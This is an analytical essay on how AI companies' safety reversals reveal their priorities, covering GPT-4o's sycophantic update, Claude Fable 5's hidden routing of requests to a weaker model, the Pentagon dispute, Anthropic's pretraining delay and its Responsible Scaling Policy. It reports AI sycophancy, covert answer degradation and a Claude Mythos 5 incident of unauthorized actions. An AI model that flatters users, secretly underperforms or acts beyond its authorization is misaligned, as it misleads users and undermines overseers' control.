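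The decision to launch the update is more informative than the decision to withdraw it. OpenAI could have delayed the launch with little disruption, because it expected the change to be a "fairly subtle update" and had not announced it. Launching anyway suggests that the company gave its experts' doubts little weight when test results were good. But the doubts were vague, and OpenAI says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not a primary focus at the time. Managers may have thought the stakes were low, so the launch doesn't show that they were careless about risks they took seriously.

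OpenAI's list of tests that could stop a launch is also evidence of its priorities, since the company drew it up before anyone complained. These tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI used tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception mainly to track progress. So it had already decided that it could release a model that failed in these ways, though possibly because it lacked good measurements.

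### A promise that is hard to check

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try certain updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

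Outsiders can check the last of these promises by reading release notes, but they will find it much harder to learn whether OpenAI has blocked launches on its experts' advice. If the experts object to an update and the company holds it back, the public never sees the update and may never hear of the objection. An update released over their objections looks like any other launch. The public learned of the testers' doubts about the April update because OpenAI chose to publish them.

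The wording also leaves room for disagreement, because OpenAI didn't specify how many experts must object, how strongly, or who decides. It could launch despite mild objections and reasonably say it had kept its word. Only people or records inside the company could settle whether it had. Without them, OpenAI would run little risk of being caught breaking the promise, so the promise is fairly weak evidence of its priorities.

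OpenAI took some risk by publishing the testers' doubts, which gave critics better material than the vague first statement had. That risk makes the account more believable on this point. The account is less useful on motives, because OpenAI describes the episode throughout as a failure of measurement and doesn't say whether growth targets or rivals affected the launch.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users protested strongly (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Some users had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

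The return of GPT-4o was arguably a step away from caution, although it did not bring back the April version that OpenAI had withdrawn. In its May account, OpenAI had listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that sycophancy raises. Three months later, it restored GPT-4o partly because people missed how the model talked to them.

Abruptly removing a model that people depend on can hurt them, and a careful company might reasonably bring it back while they adjust. But OpenAI restored the model only for people who paid, though free users could be just as attached to it. The cost of running an additional model for everyone may explain that limit, but it is also what one would expect from a company trying to keep its subscribers.

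OpenAI originally removed GPT-4o to replace an old model with a new one, as software companies often do, and didn't mention safety as a reason in its later account. The removal therefore doesn't count as a sacrifice for safety either. If OpenAI had removed the model because of users' attachment to it and then restored it under pressure, the return would be much stronger evidence about the company's priorities.

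On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered what people had liked about it, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The percentage may understate demand. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and if it includes free users who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was higher.

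The announcement distressed some users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some were trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company went ahead this time, removing the model from ChatGPT on the planned date but keeping it available through the API, which developers use to build models into their own products. If OpenAI had come to regard GPT-4o as dangerous, it would probably have restricted developers' access as well. Its decision fits better with its stated reasons, which were low usage and a wish to concentrate on newer models.

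The two GPT-4o reversals are more useful together than separately. A company that gives vocal users what they ask for would have made both. A safety-led company would almost certainly have withdrawn the faulty update but might have refused to restore the model. Suppose, as before, that a safety-led company withdraws a faulty update quickly 90 percent of the time and a revenue-led one 80 percent. Suppose also that the safety-led company restores a model like GPT-4o half the time, because sudden removal can do harm, and the revenue-led company 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for the pair is then about 0.63, so an observer who began at even odds would end 38 percent confident that the company is safety-led. Nearly all of that change comes from the model's return.

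### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers forced a narrower change in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, which it had withheld from the public in April. It disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, that it would send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the anger that followed among AI researchers.

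Anthropic gave way on Wednesday over the secrecy of the limits but kept the limits themselves. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

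Keeping the limits secret had a possible safety benefit. People who quietly receive worse answers may not realize there is a limit to evade, while a visible refusal lets them reword the request until it gets through. But an honest researcher could also waste weeks on poor answers and wrongly conclude that an idea doesn't work. That presumably explains the strong word "sabotaged" in the headline of Dent (2026), *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. By making the limits visible, Anthropic may have traded a little protection for its customers' trust, and a company with almost any priorities could have done the same.

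The limits that Anthropic kept against its users' wishes are not clearly better evidence of its priorities, because a company that cared only about revenue might also have kept a limit on AI development. Anthropic explained the limits partly by national security, saying, for example, that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. But its terms of service also forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, a restriction it called standard in the industry. A limit on AI development therefore protects Anthropic's commercial lead as well as the national interest.

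Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, suggested a way to separate the two motives. If the aim is to slow down AI that improves itself, he argued, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing because the leader would be holding itself back. But rivals with access to the best model could use it to overtake the leader and advance the frontier themselves. Still, Anthropic would lose something commercially by limiting its own use, while it may benefit from limiting customers who might become competitors.

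The timing of the reversal adds little evidence about Anthropic's priorities. Earlier that month, the company had confidentially filed to go public, which gave it a reason to end a public argument quickly. But it had a similar reason to avoid the argument, and it had still disclosed the hidden limits in its own document, where a patient reader could find them.

### Image tools at Meta and xAI

In July 2026 Meta introduced an image model called Muse Image and a feature that let people ask for pictures inspired by public Instagram accounts. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, could use the photos on those accounts as a reference. Meta said existing privacy controls applied and users could manage whether the tool drew on their public content.

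Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that screenshots spread quickly and people asked whether they had ever knowingly agreed to the feature. Privacy advocates argued that controls mean little if most people don't understand them. Meta removed the feature less than a week after introducing it but kept Muse Image itself. The company said it had paused the rollout after listening to feedback and wanted more time to refine the tool before deciding whether to bring it back.

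Meta gave up one feature of a larger product and kept the option of restoring it. It also had several reasons to act, including that European regulators were already examining how companies use personal data in AI. The withdrawal was right by the standards of Meta's critics, but it would have made business sense even for a company with no interest in privacy. Meta's decision to launch the tool with controls that people had to find for themselves is somewhat better evidence of its priorities, although many technology companies make the same choice.

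Such withdrawals had become common by the summer. Stan (2026) notes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted only a day. OpenAI had begun to withdraw its GPT-4o update three days after completing the release. Three companies with quite different reputations all took a few days or less, which supports the prediction about similar speeds. The support is weak, however, because the list includes only cases in which a company gave way and omits any faulty features that companies quietly left in place.

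The harm was far more serious at xAI. People used its Grok chatbot to make fabricated sexual images of real people, including children, and *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions the global condemnation that followed. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image editing in stages. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries, so xAI's eventual restrictions are little evidence of what it values, and the order and timing of the stages are better evidence. A company that first limits who can use a harmful tool, and only later what the tool can make, has tried to keep it in service, while one that switches the tool off at once and restores the harmless parts later has accepted a loss to stop the harm sooner.

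### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI changed course on erotic conversations in ChatGPT more than once. According to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, the company loosened its Model Spec early in 2025 so that it prohibited outright only sexual content involving minors. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company tried to resist products that could "juice growth or revenue" but would be badly misaligned with its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

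Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, starting in December. OpenAI presented the plan as part of a principle of treating adults like adults. Critics objected at once, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Altman's defiant response.

OpenAI postponed its version of ChatGPT for adults from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In January it still reported progress, but in March it postponed the launch again. A spokesperson quoted by Android Authority (2026) said the company wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as gains in intelligence and personality. Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it would first conduct long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

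The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, lists several obstacles. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included such content also described illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out. Members of the company's advisory board warned of unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project served the company's mission.

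Age checks were another problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behavior instead of requiring identity documents, and its internal tests found an error rate of about 10 percent. The share of minors mistaken for adults could have been higher or lower than that. If it were also 10 percent, and 5 million minors used ChatGPT, about 500,000 of them could have reached the explicit content.

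Some investors questioned the plan for a different reason, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They preferred a combination of ChatGPT and coding tools aimed at businesses. In the same week, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in. The company was generally dropping side projects, including ones that raised different safety questions.

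The plan was still on hold on 6 September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI has postponed the product but has not ruled it out, so a later launch would not break any promise as long as the research comes first.

The Next Web sees the decision to shelve the feature as a sign that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent were beginning to correct the company's course. That may be so, but by March the commercial case for the feature had weakened along with the safety case. OpenAI could have stopped because of the risk to minors and vulnerable adults, or because the likely income didn't justify the legal and reputational damage. It also could not yet make the product work as intended, which explains the decision at least as well as either motive.

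The October announcement is more telling. Only two months earlier, Altman had used a sexual product as his example of revenue the company was turning down for the sake of its mission. The comparison isn't exact, because an avatar designed to act as a sexual companion differs from erotica written at an adult's request, and the looser Model Spec shows that OpenAI had been moving towards more freedom for adults since early in the year. Even so, the company set a public launch date before it had solved the problems with filtering and age checks, and a company that put safety first would more likely have waited.

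### Which cases separate the explanations

In the table, a likelihood ratio above 1 favors the view that the company is safety-led, and a ratio below 1 favors the view that it is revenue-led. The ratings are judgments based on the circumstances of each case, because nobody has measured how often either kind of company makes such decisions.

| Decision | Source of pressure | What changed and what stayed | Did safety and revenue conflict? | Ratio |
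|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good user tests, against some experts' doubts | More agreeable model | Mildly, since waiting was cheap | Below 1 |
| OpenAI rolls the update back, April 2025 | Users | Earlier version restored; GPT-4o kept | Little | Near 1 |
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o, August 2025 | Subscribers | Old model returns for those who pay | Arguably | Below 1 |
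| OpenAI announces erotica, October 2025 | Users who wanted fewer restrictions | Launch planned for December | Yes | Below 1 |
| xAI restricts Grok's image editing, January 2026 | Global condemnation | Limits added in stages | Little, given the legal risk | Near 1 |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Low usage | Gone from ChatGPT; kept in the API | Little | Near 1 |
| OpenAI shelves erotica, March 2026 | Staff, advisers, investors | No launch date; research first | Little by then | Near 1 |
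| Anthropic reveals Fable 5's limits, June 2026 | AI researchers | Secrecy ended; limits kept | Unclear | Near 1 |
| Meta withdraws Instagram feature, July 2026 | Users, privacy advocates | Feature paused; image model kept | Little | Near 1 |

Every withdrawal or restriction in the table has a ratio near 1, because in each case the company had a business reason to do what its critics wanted. OpenAI made all three decisions that favor one explanation over the other. Two made a model available to users, and the third was the plan to offer erotica, which OpenAI later shelved.

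How much these three decisions should change an observer's view of OpenAI depends on guesses about how likely different companies would be to make them. Suppose a safety-led company had a 50 percent chance of launching the April update, a 50 percent chance of restoring GPT-4o and a 25 percent chance of announcing the erotica plan, while a revenue-led company's chances were 80, 90 and 50 percent. If the decisions were independent, an observer who started at even odds would end up 15 percent confident that OpenAI is safety-led. With milder guesses, in which each decision is 1.25 times as likely from a revenue-led company, the observer would end up 34 percent confident.

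Both calculations probably overstate the evidence. The same managers made all three decisions, and a single belief, that adults should be free to choose how a chatbot talks to them, would make both the return of GPT-4o and the erotica plan more likely even if those managers cared about safety. The cases also don't support a ranking of the companies. OpenAI has more decisions in the table partly because it published an unusually detailed account of one mistake and because journalists followed its plans for erotica for months. Anthropic, Meta and xAI each appear once, and companies with very different priorities could have acted as they did.

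## Costly decisions towards caution: refusals, delays and withheld releases

Some cautious decisions have gone against a company's immediate commercial interests, unlike most product withdrawals. In 2026 Anthropic refused the US military's terms and later delayed training a new model, while Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, deliberately made a model worse at hacking. How much these decisions reveal about the companies' priorities depends on what each company expected to lose and gain.

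### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic prohibited customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production.

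Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He supported most military uses of AI, but argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon then carried out its first threat and issued the designation, which stops military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The contract itself was a small sacrifice. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic reported in February. A company might give up that much for the publicity alone. Within days of the refusal, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

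The designation threatened far more revenue than the contract did. In March Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. He was asking the court to block the designation, so he had a reason to stress the harm. But the company knew about the threat when it refused. If its managers saw a 50 percent chance of a designation that would cost $3 billion, their expected loss was $1.5 billion plus the $100 million a year from the contract, or about 11 percent of annual revenue.

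Anthropic's revenue rate grew very quickly, reaching about $81 billion by the end of October, so new customers more than replaced any it had lost. The refusal still reflected what managers expected at the time, so this later growth doesn't make it a cheap decision. Forecasts from February would show whether they feared losing billions or assumed that the courts would quickly intervene.

The courts have since reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13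 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month.

These rulings concern the government's powers, not Anthropic's motives, but they help show the consequences of its refusal. Companies usually face penalties for breaking their word, but the government penalized Anthropic for keeping its limits, which makes keeping them stronger evidence of its priorities. The September ruling also ended any hope of a quick victory shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic kept fighting, although a company that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to settle then.

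Recruitment could still explain much of this. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to name that practice to the companies they turned down. If accepting the Pentagon's terms had driven away a few dozen leading researchers, it could have cost Anthropic more than the contract was worth. Evidence from private negotiations would help separate this motive from principle. For example, if Anthropic has refused similar terms from another government without telling anyone, it can't have done so to impress recruits.

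The refusal is also a poor guide to how Anthropic would handle a dangerous model of its own. In the same month that it held firm on what a customer may do with Claude, the company dropped its commitment to pause when its own safeguards fall short. Nobody could have predicted both decisions from a single estimate of how much Anthropic values safety.

### OpenAI and Google in the same market

Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted all lawful uses but claimed to have kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it would uphold these limits by relying on existing law, running the models only in the cloud, and involving its own staff. Critics replied that existing law allows much of what most people would call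 mass surveillance, such as analyzing personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

A few days later OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract. The new wording ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the models without a further change to the contract. Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

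OpenAI gave up almost nothing by amending the contract to be more cautious, because the Pentagon accepted the change and OpenAI kept the business. The decision to sign is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities. It suggests that OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to trust the government's reading of the law, though Altman also said he wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. If the Pentagon really did grant OpenAI the limits it had refused Anthropic, politics or personal hostility may explain part of what Anthropic suffered. The full text of both contracts would help settle this, but the public has seen only extracts.

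In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a project to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.

This sequence fits the theory of time inconsistency. The pledge calmed Google's staff when the company made it, but keeping it became expensive once the military started buying advanced AI. Google's leaders, however, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. If that was the real reason, Google should still turn down lucrative surveillance work that has nothing to do with national security. If it accepts such work, revenue becomes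 the better explanation.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic itself chose to move the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that these models required a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

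During the pretraining delay, Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers lose nothing immediately, because every existing Claude model remains on sale.

Amodei announced several other measures in the same essay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment and security work, and it was now moving more than 100 others. Constantin notes that they include several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals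 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Constantin reports that this delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, treats the pause as still in force, while Rojas describes it in the past tense. The timing matters because Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The pause would have cost the company sales if it held those models back earlier in the autumn, but few sales so far if it began after 9 November, when Anthropic had just launched its best products.

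The staff transfers may be the most convincing part of the announcement. More than 100 people know whether they have really changed jobs, so the company could not easily fake the transfers. It also loses their work on new models every day. The 14-day wait is short but affects something Anthropic considers vital. Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals without such AI. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited the same process for its latest Gemini model a day before Amodei's essay.

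Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay will cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the next model would make the company's annualized revenue grow by an extra $300 million a week. A six-week delay would then leave annualized revenue $1.8 billion lower than it would have been. If that gap lasted a year, Anthropic would lose $1.8 billion, or about 2 percent of its current annualized revenue. The loss would be smaller if continued research made up some of the lost time, and larger if a rival won customers permanently.

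Amodei points out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reports METR's recent estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in late 2025.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated how far the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI. Its forecasters use a model of AI "takeoff", a period in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, to compare when certain capabilities arrive with and without a given policy. According to Lifland, the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, although his group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

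The effect is small mainly because research continues. Anthropic's staff can still use existing models to run experiments and build what they learn into the January training run. The delay also happens only once, whereas the effects of a waiting period accumulate because it applies to every new model.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study waiting periods before artificial superintelligence (ASI), including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. They explain that a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable.

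| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
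| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are uncertain. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The estimates for the 14-day wait depend on Anthropic keeping it up throughout takeoff, but the company has promised it only as an experiment.

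They also leave out the security work Anthropic wanted the time for. Six weeks of that work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date as they otherwise would.

The estimates do bear on how much the decision reveals about Anthropic's values, because the bound for a broken promise also works in reverse. Keep C for the commercial cost, v for the value of avoiding a catastrophe and r for the expected reduction in its probability, and let G be everything the company gains from the delay apart from safety. It will delay only if

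vr + G ≥ C.

Suppose a delay costs a company C, brings it other benefits worth G, and is expected to lower the probability of a catastrophe by r. Choosing to delay then implies that v, the value the company places on avoiding the catastrophe, is at least (C − G)/r. With C at $1.8 billion and G at $0.8 billion, v must be at least $1 trillion if the company expects to lower the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and at least $10 trillion if it expects a hundredth of a point. A figure that high would be several times the value of the entire company. The company could sincerely value avoiding a catastrophe that much, but an observer should also suspect that the other benefits of delaying are larger than they look.

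### Rival explanations for the delay

Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Ortutay reports that they closed 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45. For a company worth roughly $1 trillion, that is a gain of more than $100 billion, far beyond any plausible cost of the delay. But the rise may have had other causes. Nolan mentions rumors from the weekend before that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Amodei also could not have counted on such a reaction when he decided on the delay.

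The share listing is a weaker explanation than its timing suggests. Anthropic had raised $81 billion and begun trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Its prospectus had already disclosed that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against the theft of model weights, as EconoTimes describes. The disclosure was in the original filing of 26 October, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic therefore disclosed the delay before investors had paid, which a company trying to hide the downsides of caution from them would not have done.

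It isn't clear whether this was the same delay. Both concerned pretraining and the security of model weights, but Amodei dates his delay from November, after the filing. If they were the same, his announcement partly repeated what was already public, and investors bought the shares knowing about the delay. If not, Anthropic delayed pretraining twice within a few months, which would be better evidence that it regularly accepts such delays.

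*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Another leading developer had already disclosed a similar pause, so this one does little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Amodei says that no incident caused the November delay, which makes that decision rarer and potentially more informative.

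Reputation is a more serious rival explanation. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company depends on researchers who care about safety, so it had good reason to answer these critics. Amodei openly presents the measures as "a demonstration of our belief" in the laws he proposes. Anthropic therefore designed them partly for an audience, though the staff transfers are still real.

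Expected regulation could also be a motive. Control of Congress changes in January, and Amodei wants a federal law limiting how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. If Congress passes one, a company that already follows similar rules will have less to change than its rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more suspicious, noting that the delay would end around when the new Congress takes office.

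Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks refining them anyway. That would make the "delay" an ordinary gap between training runs. Others thought this unlikely. One argued that Anthropic would not give up people's trust for such a small advantage, and another expected someone inside the company to expose a fake pause. RogerDearnaley said that transferring researchers was a separate sacrifice, which a gap between runs would not explain.

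A delay caused by a shortage of computing power would look similar from outside to one chosen out of caution. Anthropic's sales have grown so fast that serving customers may compete with training for the same chips. If the company used the chips reserved for pretraining to serve paying customers, the delay might even have raised its short-term revenue. Mowshowitz counted about $131 billion on hand in October, so money was not the obstacle, but a company can't always turn money into working data centers within a few weeks.

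The explanations lead to different expectations for 2027:

| If the main reason was | Outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Safety | A longer delay if the security and alignment goals remain unmet in January; staff who stay in their new jobs |
| Reputation | Training that starts on schedule whatever the results; staff who drift back when attention fades |
| Expected regulation | Voluntary limits that lapse if Congress passes no law |
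| Shareholders' approval | Limits that weaken after a disappointing quarter |
| Scarce computing power | More computing power for customers during the delay; training that begins when new data centers open |
| An ordinary gap between runs | Internal plans with no pretraining run scheduled for November |

Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures, which would provide some of this evidence. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. If Anthropic published such figures from before and during the delay, a fall in the share for capabilities research would confirm a sacrifice, unless the share for customers had risen by the same amount. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could also check whether it had planned a run for November.

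Supporters and critics often disagree more about what Anthropic should do than about what it did. RogerDearnaley thinks it is rational for a company to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone, as long as it believes it would build AI more safely than its rivals. Lifland's group would prefer that AI research pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. By that standard, the delay is inadequate even if it is sincere. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

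A likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of a safety-led company seems reasonable for now, lower than the 6 in the earlier illustration of an expensive delay. A revenue-led company facing the same public criticism and need to recruit researchers might well have announced something similar, but it would have been less likely to move its senior capabilities staff. If Anthropic extends the delay in January and loses customers as a result, the ratio should rise considerably.

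### Moonshot's weaker hacker

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

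The method suits the way Moonshot distributes its models. Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it can screen out dangerous requests. Moonshot made Kimi's weights public on 4 November, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without such screening. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder, though still possible with enough data and computing power.

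How much Moonshot sacrificed depends on the comparison. The filter lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over the previous model. That drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But Moonshot still gave the public a model far better at hacking than its last one. The decision shows some willingness to trade performance for safety, but it doesn't show that Moonshot would hold back a powerful hacking tool.

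The commercial loss was probably small. Security firms may want a model that can attack their own systems, but most customers choose a general model for other reasons. The filter didn't ruin Kimi's standing, since Kimi led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot may also have gained from announcing the filter. Foreign businesses might be more willing to use a Chinese model whose developer takes precautions, and governments might be slower to restrict it. Limited computing power could also explain the score, since a company that lacked the capacity for more training on hacking tasks might present a disappointing result as a deliberate choice. Moonshot could address that suspicion by explaining how it obtained the 90.5 percent figure. If it measured that score on an otherwise identical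 model without the filter, the comparison would show that the filter caused the fall.

Because the weights are public, researchers can test part of the case without Moonshot's help. They could retrain Kimi on the kind of material the company removed and measure how much it costs to recover the missing 9.5 points. If a few hundred dollars is enough, the filter offers little protection, and Moonshot's engineers probably knew that. If it takes a large and expensive effort, the company gained some safety by giving up those points. Moonshot's next release will be a harder test of its caution, particularly if a rival's unfiltered model has overtaken Kimi by then.

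## A dropped promise in detail: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms. The reversal is unusually well documented. Every version of the RSP is still online, staff have argued about the change in public, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained at length why he wanted it.

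### The promise and its exits

In its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and more capable ones would need stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

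Suppose Anthropic had trained a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and users kept finding ways around its refusals. This policy would have barred the company from releasing the model until it fixed the problem. If the company also could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would have had to stop training more capable models.

The first escape clause was narrow. Williams and Freund quote it as referring to an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself would help in the defense. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk.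 If it used the clause, it had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could trigger the wider clause, but only by reaching the threshold first or coming close to it. The clause did not allow Anthropic to be the first to pass a threshold without the required safeguards.

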